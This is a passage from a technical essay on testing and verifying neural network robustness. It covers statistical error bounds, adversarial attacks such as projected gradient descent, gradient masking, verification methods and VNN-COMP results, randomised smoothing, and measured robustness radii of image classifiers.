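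The condition that most often fails is that the sample must match the inputs in use. Goldman and Tsotsos explain that makers of image datasets typically choose a list of classes and fill each one with pictures from search engines or their own cameras. Survey statisticians call this quota sampling, and it has no general guarantee of accuracy. A dataset collected from the internet cannot include pictures that aren't there. Goldman and Tsotsos also cite a study in which existing classifiers did much worse on new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet than on the original ones, though researchers had assembled the new sets by the original procedure.

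Collecting more images doesn't solve the problem if they come from the same biased process. In one of Goldman and Tsotsos's calculations, someone collects half of all the images in a population, and the correlation between an image being collected and the network classifying it correctly is about 0.1. The resulting estimate of accuracy is only as good as one from a random sample of 100 images. The network's accuracy on the collected half differs from its accuracy on the whole population by about 5 percentage points, and having so many images doesn't help anyone detect the difference.

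Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that there is little statistical foundation for evaluating models with withheld test sets. This seems right when nobody can describe how the data were selected, but they accept that a random sample gives accurate results, and such a sample is sometimes available. If a hospital keeps every X-ray it takes in a year, and its X-rays don't change much from year to year, the collection can serve as a random sample of the X-rays the network will process there. Using it to evaluate the network for other hospitals also requires assuming that their X-rays follow the same distribution.

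Biased selection of test inputs is a problem whether or not a network is robust. A network tested only on sunny streets may fail in fog, and a guarantee for changes of up to 8/255 per colour value won't help, because robustness can help only with differences that are small in the chosen metric.

### Inputs that differ slightly from the tested ones

A camera's sensor may become a little noisier with age, or someone may alter images on purpose. Suppose we can describe every input in use as follows. Nature draws an input x with true label y from the same distribution as the test inputs, and something then changes x into x′, by a distance of at most r and without changing the true label. Since x′ lies in the ball around x, the network can get x′ wrong only if that ball contains a wrong answer. Therefore:

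error rate in use ≤ share of draws x whose ball contains a wrong answer = 1 − robust accuracy at radius r

The right-hand side is the robust error. The limit holds whether the change is random, systematic or chosen by an attacker who knows the network, because no change within a ball can cause a wrong answer if the ball contains none. But before the change, each kind of input must be as frequent in use as in testing. The limit doesn't apply if 1% of test images show streets at night and 50% of images in use do, even though each night image may well be close to a possible test image.

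Suppose networks A and B each classify 9,500 of 10,000 random test images correctly. A verification program certifies that A is correct throughout the ball around each of 5,600 of these images, but it certifies B for none of them.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct test answers | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Correct answers with a certificate for the ball | 5,600 | 0 |
| Error rate if inputs in use are like the test inputs | 3.6% to 6.4% | 3.6% to 6.4% |
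| Highest possible error rate if every input may change by up to r | about 45% | 100% |

For A, 44% of the sample lacks a certificate, and Hoeffding's inequality adds a little over one percentage point for sampling error. For B, the test results are compatible with any error rate up to 100%. Schwalbe and Schels are right in the sense that both networks have the same record on unaltered images, but only A's record gives any guarantee about altered ones.

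But a guarantee that A is wrong at most 45% of the time is too weak for a safety system. A's actual error rate may also be far lower, because the limit is calculated as if every change were the most damaging one possible. The limit is useful only when the certified share is close to the clean accuracy.

The limit also improves if only some inputs change. Suppose 10% of the inputs in use change by up to r, and that which ones change has nothing to do with what they show. Leaving sampling error aside, the error rate is then at most:

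- for A: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 44% = 8.9%
- for B: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5%

So we can set a meaningful limit even for a network with no certificates if we know that altered inputs are rare. The assumption behind this calculation would not hold if an attacker could choose which inputs to alter.

Attack results cannot replace the certificates, because they give only a lower limit on the robust error and the calculation needs an upper limit. If an attack on B finds wrong answers in the balls around 4,000 of the 10,000 test images, B's robust error on the sample is at least 40% and could still be 100%. B might also be more robust than its zero certificates suggest, since a verification program can fail to find a proof that exists. The tests would then still give no guarantee for altered inputs, because the testers could not prove the robustness that B has.

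Inputs in use may not always meet the condition. A faint increase in sensor noise may keep every colour value within 8/255 of its original value. Moving the camera slightly will not, because even a one-pixel shift can change colour values by much more than that. If a share s of the inputs in use falls outside the condition, the limit rises by s, so with s = 10%, A's limit goes from about 45% to about 55%. Raising r takes in more inputs but lowers the certified share, and beyond a certain radius the true labels begin to change.

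### Failure rates too low to measure

An error rate known to within 1.4 percentage points is of little use when a system may fail only once in a million times. Hoeffding's inequality is much too loose for such rates: an interval of plus or minus one in a million would require about 1.8 trillion tests. There is a better calculation for the case in which the system passes every test. If each input causes a failure with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of n tests without failure is (1 − p)^n. To support a claim that the failure rate is below p at 95% confidence, n must be large enough to bring this probability down to 0.05:

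n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

Showing with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. If one test fails, it takes about 4.7 million.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used the same model of failures to show how far aviation requirements exceed what testing can demonstrate. They considered a system that processes ten inputs per second and may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. The failure probability per input must then be below 2.78 × 10^−15. Showing this takes about 10^15 tests without failure by the formula above, or over three million years at a tenth of a second per test. They also calculated that the expected time until the first failure is about 1.1 million years for one copy of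 the system and 114 years for 10,000 copies running in parallel.

Some requirements are less strict. Goldman and Tsotsos list the failure rates that the International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, allows at its four safety levels. Even at the highest level, equipment that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown system, may fail once in 10,000 uses. About 30,000 random tests without a failure could support that rate. They also mention a limit for road vehicles of one failure in 10^8 driving hours, but test drives can't show in a practical time that a vehicle meets it.

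At such rates, testing would be easier if each test counted for more than one input. Robustness may make this possible for a system with five input values, because certified balls can cover the whole input space. For images, a certificate covers altered versions of the tested image but no other images. Suppose a network is certified correct throughout the ball around each of 10,000 random test images. By the calculation above, the certificate would fail for no more than about 3 in 10,000 inputs in use, at 95% confidence. The error rate would stay within that limit even if every input changed by up to r, which is a far stronger guarantee than clean accuracy gives. But lowering the limit to one in a million would still take three million random inputs, as many as without certificates, and each would need its own certificate.

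### A theorem about training error

Xu and Mannor (2012), in *Robustness and Generalization*, proved a well-known theorem that if a training method is robust in a certain sense, the network it produces will do about as well on new data as on its training data. They measure errors by a loss, a number that is higher for worse answers, up to a maximum M.

In their definition, a method is (K, ε)-robust if one can divide the set of all labelled inputs into K cells so that, whenever a training example and any other labelled input fall into the same cell, the network's losses on the two differ by at most ε. The theorem then states that, for n independent training examples and with probability at least 1 − δ:

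|expected loss on new data − average loss on the training data| ≤ ε + M × √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) ÷ n)

The proof compares the two losses cell by cell. Within a cell that contains training examples, the loss on new inputs differs from the loss on those examples by at most ε, which gives the first term. The training set may also contain too many examples from some cells and too few from others, relative to how often new inputs fall into them. A standard inequality limits the sum of these discrepancies, and each changes the average loss by at most M times its size, which gives the second term.

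With a maximum loss of 1, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the second term depends on K as follows.

| Number of cells K | Second term |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 1.18 |

With 1,000 cells, the expected loss could exceed the training loss by up to 0.37 plus the within-cell term ε. With 10,000 cells, the bound is above the largest possible loss, so it doesn't rule out any value of the expected loss.

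The number of cells grows very fast with the number of input values. If we cut the range of each of ten values in half, we get 2^10 = 1,024 cells, about as many as in the middle row. Doing the same for the 3,072 values of a small colour image gives 2^3,072 cells, or about 10^925. These cells would still contain very different pictures, because half the range of a colour value is far wider than any radius used in robustness experiments. ε would therefore probably be large. Smaller cells would reduce ε but increase K further.

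The theorem also concerns training data, whereas Schwalbe and Schels write about test data. A network adapts to its training examples, so it could memorise every one and fail on everything else. Hoeffding's inequality in the form used above doesn't apply to these examples, because it requires a network chosen without regard to the sample. Xu and Mannor use robustness to rule out this kind of memorising. A random test set avoids the problem. For 10,000 test inputs the uncertainty is 0.014, against 0.37 + ε from the theorem with 1,000 cells. So the theorem gives a reason to expect robust training methods to generalise, but it doesn't support discounting a correct answer on held-out data.

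A later paper, *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2022), reduced the dependence on K. It replaced K in the main term with the number of cells that contain at least one training example, so K itself enters only through its logarithm. This is a large improvement when the data cluster in a few cells. But when the cells are cut directly from pixel values, K is 2^3,072, and its natural logarithm is still about 2,100, which is large compared with 10,000 examples.

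Than and colleagues (2024), in *Gentle Local Robustness Implies Generalization*, found a different fault in the earlier bounds. When classes overlap, even the best possible classifier makes some errors, and the bounds don't converge to its true error however much data one collects. They proposed bounds that depend on how the trained network behaves in each region, and reported that two of these were often informative for large networks trained on ImageNet. Such results may eventually explain why networks with millions of weights generalise, but a developer with a random test set can measure the error rate without them.

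### A perfect test score from an unstable network

Accuracy on clean test images does not, in general, show how robust a network is, so network B's 95% accuracy cannot make up for its lack of certificates. Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023) proved this in *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*. They constructed families of two-class data distributions in which inputs with different labels are always at least a fixed distance apart. For each of these distributions, there is a network that classifies all training and test examples correctly, although nearly half of the examples have arbitrarily close neighbours to which it gives the other label.

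More exactly, for any q between 0 and 1/2, the probability that at least (1/2 − q) × M of M examples are unstable in this way is at least 1 − exp(−2q²M). With 10,000 examples and q = 0.02, the probability that at least 4,800 are unstable is at least about 99.97%. A random small change will almost certainly alter the label of any unstable example, because the probability that it doesn't is at most 1 in 2^n, where n is the number of input values.

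A network can label test examples correctly even when they lie exactly on its decision boundary. For example, a network might assign one label to everything inside an n-dimensional box, including its edges, and the other label to everything outside. An example at a corner of the box gets the right label, but a small random step from that corner stays inside only if all n coordinates move inwards, which has probability 1 in 2^n. A wide gap between the classes doesn't prevent this, because the network's boundary is at the edge of the gap instead of the middle.

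Another network of the same architecture also makes no errors on the same data and is robust at every example, and its weights can be arbitrarily close to those of the first. Training that looks only at errors on the examples therefore doesn't favour the robust network, and Bastounis and colleagues show that keeping the weights small doesn't solve the problem. A tester who sees only the labelled answers can't tell the two networks apart either. The survey by Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin describes a companion result, in which every accurate network of a given size must be unstable on certain well-separated data, while a larger network can be both accurate and stable.

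These proofs show that such cases exist on data designed for the purpose, but not how common they are. Real networks also behave differently from the one in the proof. Random noise flips that network's label at nearly half of its examples, whereas the digit classifier of Szegedy and colleagues withstood random noise nearly twice as strong as the adversarial changes that made it fail. The theorem is also consistent with Hoeffding's inequality. If the inputs in use follow the constructed distribution exactly, the unstable network hardly ever makes a mistake, as its test results indicate, and it fails only when something changes the inputs.

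Another part of the theorem by Bastounis and colleagues shows that a network can be robust at every example the developers hold and unstable at a future one. They conclude that there is "no guarantee whatsoever" that the certificate will remain valid. This is correct for an individual future input but too pessimistic about the share of future inputs that fail, because if 10,000 random inputs are all certified, that share is at most about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. In their construction, a new input is unstable with probability k/2^(n+1), where k is a constant and n is the number of input values. For k = 1 and n = 20, that is about one in two million. To show by sampling that instability is that rare, developers would need certificates at about six million random inputs, and the number doubles with each additional input value.

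## How far around a test input do networks keep their answer?

Every correctly classified input has a critical radius, the largest radius at which the ball around it contains no wrong answer. Computing it exactly is rarely practical, so researchers bound it from above and below. If an attack finds a wrong answer at distance d, the critical radius is smaller than d, and if a proof rules out wrong answers in the ball of radius r, the critical radius is at least r. Katz and colleagues had both kinds of result for two of their collision-avoidance inputs, which puts the critical radius of each between 0.025 and 0.05. The gap between the two bounds is often much wider for image networks.

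### Searching the ball with gradients

The usual attack is projected gradient descent, which Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) built their work on in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It repeats, in smaller steps, the one-step shortcut that Goodfellow and colleagues used on MNIST. The attacker needs a loss L that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and the gradient of L, which lists how fast L rises as each input value rises. Training already requires software that computes gradients, so an attacker who has the network's weights can easily compute this one.

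For an L-infinity ball of radius ε around an image x with label y, the attack runs as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every input value by a small amount α, upwards where its gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative.
4. Project the result back into the ball: reset any value that is now more than ε from its original to the nearest permitted value, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
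5. Repeat from the second step, typically for some tens of rounds, and stop if the label is wrong.
6. If the label is still right at the end, restart from another random point.

In symbols, one round is x′ ← Π(x′ + α × sign(∇L(x′, y))), where Π is the projection. Suppose a colour value starts at 0.500, with ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255. Four upward steps take it to 0.531, the edge of the ball. A fifth would take it to 0.539, so the projection returns it to 0.531.

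For a linear classifier, one large gradient step is enough to find the highest loss in the ball, because the classifier's gradient is the same everywhere. A deep network's gradient changes along the way, so several small steps usually find a higher loss than one large one. The small steps can still stop at a point where the loss is higher than at all nearby points but lower than somewhere else in the ball, so the attack restarts from different points.

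### Attacks that fail for the wrong reason

Madry and colleagues found that testing a network with a weak attack can be misleading. A CIFAR-10 network trained on images from a one-step attack classified 95.1% of such images correctly at a radius of 8/255. Projected gradient descent, a stronger attack, reduced its accuracy to 0% at the same radius.

Stronger attacks can fail too if the gradient carries no useful information. Suppose a developer adds a step that rounds every colour value to one of a few levels before the network sees it. A tiny change to a colour value usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the attack has no direction to follow. The wrong answers are still in the ball. Researchers call this gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner studied defences that cause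 it, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) sets out the three types they distinguished:

- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, as in the rounding example.
- Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defence randomises the network or its input.
- Exploding or vanishing gradients often come from defences that run a network many times in succession, so that the gradient becomes extremely large or small.

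Athalye and colleagues developed a way around each. Where a rounding step blocks the gradient, the attacker can run the network with the rounding but compute the gradient as if the step passed its input through unchanged. Against a randomised defence, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Where the obstacle is a long chain of computations, a change of variables can remove the chain. They examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine learning conference that were claimed, without proof, to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

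Testers can look for signs that a defence is masking its gradients. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes a strong sign, which is that attacks that don't use the network's gradients succeed where attacks that do use them fail. An attacker with full access can do anything that one without it can, so this result means the gradient-based attack has gone wrong. Other signs are that an attack with one step works better than an attack with many, that random sampling finds wrong answers the attack missed, or that a larger radius doesn't help the attacker. But a defence can pass these checks and still mask its gradients, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They found that researchers had begun to treat a list of five such signs as a sufficient test.

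Croce and Hein (2020) tried to make evaluation depend less on the tester's skill in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. Their program AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as a failure if any attack succeeds. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. One of these uses a loss that doesn't change when all the network's scores are multiplied by a constant, because large scores can otherwise make the gradient vanish. The third attack looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help the attack, without using gradients. They ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published networks and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all cases but one, often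 by more than 10 percentage points.

AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, has since become a common standard, and Bartoldson and colleagues used it to get the 73.71% they reported for their CIFAR-10 network. It makes careless overestimates of robustness less likely, but it can still miss a weakness that an attack written for a particular network would find.

### Solving the problem exactly

A proof has to cover every point in the ball. This is possible in principle for networks built from ReLU neurons. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs h = max(0, z), so it is either on, with h = z, or off, with h = 0. Once we fix which neurons are on, the network is a linear function, and a standard program can find the lowest score of the correct class relative to the others. The difficulty is the number of on-off patterns. A collision-avoidance network like the one Katz and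 colleagues checked has 300 ReLU neurons, so it can have up to 2^300 patterns, about 2 × 10^90.

Exact methods try to rule out most patterns without visiting them. Katz and colleagues' program is an SMT solver, a type of program that combines logical case analysis with arithmetic. It splits a neuron into its two cases only when it can't otherwise make progress. Another approach, mixed-integer programming, gives each neuron a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and needs a lower limit l and an upper limit u on z, with l below zero and u above it. Four inequalities then describe the neuron exactly:

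- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z
- h ≤ u × a
- h ≤ z − l × (1 − a)

The constraints force h = z when a = 1 and h = 0 when a = 0. Commercial solvers can then search the ball for a point where another class scores higher. Given enough time and memory, both approaches either find a wrong answer or prove that there is none. But the worst-case time grows exponentially because the problem is NP-complete.

If z can't change sign within the ball, the neuron is always on or always off and needs no variable. Narrow limits on z therefore save a lot of work, so programs need a fast way to compute them.

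### Interval and linear bounds

Interval bound propagation computes such limits layer by layer. Take one ReLU neuron with z = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.1, and an input with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3. At the input itself, z = 0.2. With an L-infinity radius of 0.1:

- x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.4
- lowest z: 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.4 + 0.1 = −0.3
- highest z: 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7
- h = max(0, z) therefore lies between 0 and 0.7

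These limits are exact for a single neuron but become loose when a later layer combines several neurons. Suppose a second neuron computes k = max(0, 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.6), and the correct class leads by k − h. The second neuron's sum is always 0.5 higher than z, so k lies between 0.2 and 1.2. Interval arithmetic then gives a lowest lead of 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5, which doesn't prove that the answer stays the same. The true lowest lead is 0.2, which occurs when z is −0.3, where k is 0.2 and h is 0. The interval bound is too low because it is calculated from separate ranges for k and h, even though both depend on z.

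Linear bound propagation keeps that connection by writing limits as functions of the inputs. Between z = −0.3 and z = 0.7, the ReLU curve never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends, which gives h ≤ 0.7z + 0.21. Since k = z + 0.5 throughout the ball:

lead = z + 0.5 − h ≥ z + 0.5 − 0.7z − 0.21 = 0.3z + 0.29 ≥ 0.2

This proves that the network keeps its answer. The linear limit happens to be exact here, but in a network with thousands of neurons, the errors in such limits add up.

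When the limits are too loose, the program can branch by picking a neuron that may be on or off, treating the two cases separately and computing new limits for each. In the example, the lead is exactly 0.5 when the first neuron is on and at least 0.2 when it is off. This method, called branch and bound, keeps splitting cases until every case has a positive lead or one yields a wrong answer. Each split can double the number of cases, so the program may run out of time first. A program that only propagates bounds is much faster, but it may fail to find a proof that exists.

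### What verification programs can handle

VNN-COMP, a competition held every year since 2020, compares verification programs on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property to prove and a time limit. The 2025 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation, run on graphics processors, with branch and bound. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, note that the best programs are converging on this design. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks. A problem counts as solved if the program finds a proof or a counterexample.

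| Benchmark | Parameters | Input values | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| Fully connected networks for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 22 | 131 | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100, photographs in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet, photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 87.5% |
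| Small vision transformers for CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 62.5% |
| VGG-16 for ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 100% |

The collision-avoidance problems show how much verification has improved. When researchers first posed them, some took days to solve and attempts on others did not finish. Three programs now solve all 186, with a limit of about two minutes per problem.

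The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove a network robust. The vision transformers are tiny, with two or three layers, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. Even at a radius of only 1/255, α,β-CROWN left more than a third of the problems unsolved after 100 seconds each. VGG-16 is about 2,000 times larger, but its 18 problems range from allowing changes to a single pixel to allowing changes to every pixel, so solving them all doesn't mean that the program can prove robustness for arbitrary photographs at 8/255.

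We also can't read the solved shares as robust accuracies, because the problems were deliberately selected to be difficult. The team that proposed the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet problems first removed images that a simple bound could already verify. For the transformers, it also removed every image that projected gradient descent attacked successfully with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts.

Some of the reported proofs were false. One benchmark contains 50 problems that all have a hidden counterexample, so any reported proof is wrong. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, while NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported 12 proofs, and CORA, which came fourth, reported 18. On CIFAR-100, a program called NNV reported 190 proofs for 200 problems. The organisers allowed for tiny rounding differences when checking counterexamples, because the same counterexample can violate the property on one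 machine and not on another. With this allowance, 19 of NNV's proofs were wrong.

SobolBox, which samples points and refines the most extreme ones, reported that the property held in 795 of the 1,080 cases in a benchmark of sentence classifiers. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 and found that it held in only 433. A certificate is therefore evidence only to the extent that the program that produced it is sound. Kaulen and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that others can check.

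### Randomised smoothing

Another way to obtain a certificate is to change the classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the main result in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Start with any network f. To classify x, add random Gaussian noise to every input value, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and record the label that f gives. Do this many times and return the most common label. This majority vote defines a new classifier g. If f gives label A with probability at least p, where p is above one half, then g returns A everywhere within the Euclidean distance

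R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.964) ≈ 1.80.

The linear classifier from the first section shows where the formula comes from. Its image lay 1.80 from the decision boundary. With σ = 1, a noisy copy changes label only if the noise moves it more than 1.80 standard deviations towards the boundary, so 96.4% of copies keep the label. The formula converts this percentage back into the distance, 1.80. Cohen and colleagues proved that a straight boundary is the worst case, so a shift of less than R can't reduce A's share of the vote to one half, whatever the shape of the region in which f answers A.

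Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so the method estimates it by sampling. Suppose σ = 0.25 and 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies get label A. With 99.9% confidence, p is at least 0.989, and the radius is 0.25 × 2.29 = 0.57. If only 60,000 copies get label A, the radius is 0.06. Even if all 100,000 copies get label A, the sample only shows that p is at least 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ, or 0.95 here.

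The method doesn't depend on the network's internal structure, so it works on networks too large for exact verification. Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers on 49% of the ImageNet photographs they tested, at a Euclidean radius of 0.5. That radius is small for an image with 150,528 values. If every value changes equally, each can change by only 0.0013, or a third of one brightness level. More noise gives larger radii but makes the images harder to classify. In these experiments, accuracy on the original photographs fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.

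The guarantee applies to g, and it can hold even if the network f gives a wrong answer right next to x. If engineers test f, certify g and then install f because g is too slow, at thousands of runs per image, the certificate does not cover the installed system. If they install g, they also need to measure its clean accuracy, which can differ from that of f.

### Measured radii

Attacks alone show that ordinarily trained networks have very small critical radii on photographs. Madry and colleagues trained a large network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, and its clean accuracy was 95.2%. At a radius of 8/255, the one-step shortcut reduced this to 32.7% and projected gradient descent reduced it to 3.5%. A smaller network fell from 92.7% to 0.8%. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, lists an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy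 of 0.00% at the same radius. For these networks, the critical radius is below 8/255 at all or nearly all test images.

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2019) gave the first exact robust accuracy for an MNIST classifier. For 4.38% of the test digits, the program found a misclassified input within an L-infinity radius of 0.1. It proved that none existed for the rest, so robust accuracy was exactly 95.62%. Earlier work could guarantee only that the error was below 5.8%. The network had been specially trained to make proofs easier, so the result doesn't carry over to ordinary networks.

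A single radius also doesn't show how much the inputs differ. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, estimated the critical radius separately for each image. They tested 12 fully connected MNIST networks with ordinary training on the first 100 training digits and first 100 test digits, excluding any that a network misclassified. For each remaining digit, they searched a grid of L-infinity radii from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002, using an exact verifier with a limit of one hour per query. They recorded the largest radius at which the verifier proved that the network keeps its answer, below the smallest radius at which it found a counterexample. The 2,301 pairs of image and network took about 8,100 hours of processor time. The table shows four of the networks.

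| Network | Clean accuracy | Smallest radius, test digits | Mean radius, test digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| relu_4_1024 | 94.1% | 0.003 | 0.068 |
| net_256x4 | 99.0% | 0.011 | 0.067 |
| net | 99.6% | 0.005 | 0.038 |
| nn | 75.7% | 0.001 | 0.027 |

Across all 12 networks, the mean radius was between 0.027 and 0.068, and the smallest radius was between 0.001 and 0.011. In the network with the highest mean, the least robust test digit had a radius of 0.003, more than 20 times smaller than the average. This is less than one brightness level, so the proof for that digit covers no other image that an ordinary image file can store. If each test result applies to a range of inputs, as Schwalbe and Schels suggest, the size of that range varies greatly between tests. Clean accuracy does not reliably indicate its size either, since the network called net makes far fewer errors than relu_4_1024 but has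 a much smaller mean radius.

Which of two networks is more robust can depend on the radius tested. At a radius of 0.012, net was robust for 100% of the training digits it classified correctly, and relu_4_1024 for 93% of those it classified correctly. At 0.04, the figures were 49% for net and 66% for relu_4_1024.

In *Robustness Margin*, Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues propose fixing the permitted share of failures instead. Their margin at 5% is the radius within which 95% of correctly classified inputs keep their answer. Telling reliably which of two networks was more robust took at least 200 images when the margin was estimated directly from measured radii. A second method needed only about 100 because it assumes that the radii follow a log-normal distribution, so their logarithms follow a bell curve.

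The assumption that the radii follow a log-normal curve comes from Bosman and colleagues, who found that a standard test did not reject it for 11 of the 12 networks. It seems doubtful for the smallest radii, which matter most for safety. For one network, relu_9_200, the radii on the training digits had a mean of 0.072 and a standard deviation of 0.038. A log-normal curve with those values would put fewer than one image in a million below 0.005, yet one of the 95 digits had a recorded radius of 0.003. A time-out may have made that value too low. But when Bosman and colleagues repeated the test with 400 digits per network, it rejected the log-normal curve. They attribute the rejection to the test being too strict with large samples, though a larger sample also makes a real misfit easier to detect.

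The radii vary with both the image and the network. Bosman and colleagues ranked the test digits by radius for each network and compared the rankings. The average agreement between two networks was 0.39, with a range of 0.13 to 0.72, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. A digit that is fragile for one network may therefore be quite robust for another, so engineers who replace a network need to measure the radii again. By contrast, the distribution of radii did not differ significantly between training and test digits.

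For larger inputs, the gap between the largest proven radius and the smallest successful attack widens. On an ordinarily trained network for German traffic signs, the verifier ran out of time or memory somewhere in this gap for 63% of the test images. The gap averaged 0.010, or about two and a half brightness levels. On a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, the verifier finished no queries for 30% of the images, and Bosman and colleagues left that network out of their further analysis.

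## If one wrong answer lies near a test input, is most of the neighbourhood wrong?

Most of the neighbourhood is usually right, even when one wrong answer lies near the test input. The critical radius measures the distance to the nearest wrong answer, not how many others are nearby. Schwalbe and Schels write that each sample of a non-robust network represents only a small range of inputs, which could mean either that a wrong answer lies close by or that the network gets a large share of the nearby inputs wrong. An attacker needs only one wrong answer, so the distance to it matters for security. If nobody chooses the inputs, the share matters more, and in image networks that share is often very small even when the nearest wrong answer is very close.

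### A close boundary that noise rarely crosses

The linear classifier from the first section shows how far the two can part. Its image lies 1.80 from the decision boundary in Euclidean distance. Now add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.45 to each of the 3,072 colour values, again ignoring the limits at 0 and 1:

- typical length of the noise: 0.45 × √3,072 = 24.9, or about 55σ
- distance to the boundary: 1.80, or 4σ
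- probability that a noisy copy crosses the boundary: 1 − Φ(4) = 0.00003

Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The noise is nearly 14 times as long as the shortest change that alters the label, but it alters the label only about 3 times in 100,000, because only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can move the image across it. That part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, however many input values there are.

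If a flat boundary were only 2σ from the image, 2.3% of noisy copies would cross it, and at 1σ, 16% would. If the network classifies the image correctly, fewer than half of the copies can be wrong, because at least half of all noise moves the image away from the boundary.

Deep networks have curved boundaries. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how curved a boundary can be before the argument fails. They measured how far an image must move in a random direction before its label changes. For a linear classifier with d input values, this distance is, with high probability, of the order of √d times the shortest distance to the boundary. The factor √d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and nearly 400 for an ImageNet photograph. They proved that the same relation holds for a curved boundary if the curvature is small enough. Franceschi, Fawzi and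 Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended it to other kinds of noise.

Fawzi and colleagues also studied a case between random noise and a full attack, in which the attacker may combine only m randomly chosen directions out of d. The shortest successful change is then about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest change overall. With 1% of the directions, the factor is 10. They checked this on four networks, with 1,000 random samples for each, and the measured factor averaged between 10.4 and 11. A change ten times as long as the shortest one may still be invisible on a photograph, so a network can withstand pure noise and still fail under a disturbance that is mostly random. In one demonstration, they combined faint copies of a few words into a pattern that was invisible in the photograph, and the network labelled the result a pineapple.

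The weak point is the assumption about curvature. They couldn't measure curvature directly in so many dimensions, so they relied on two-dimensional slices through the input space, where the boundaries looked almost flat except where several classes meet.

### Networks that only look stable

In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared the effects of adversarial and random changes on image networks. They split CIFAR-10 into pairs of classes, such as aeroplanes and cats, and trained a separate network for each pair. For each correctly classified image, they computed the gradient of the loss and moved the image along it in small steps until the network's label changed. If this attack worked, they added 2,000 random changes to the original image, one at a time, each scaled up to several times the length of the attack.

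They did the same with Fashion-MNIST and German traffic signs, and they tested two ready-made networks on ImageNet. The table gives their results on test images. For the first three datasets, each figure is the median over several pairs of classes. The last three columns give the share of attackable images on which at least one of the 2,000 random changes altered the label.

| Dataset | Input values | Attackable images | Random, 2 times as long | Random, 5 times | Random, 10 times |
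|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.07% | – | – | 1.4% |

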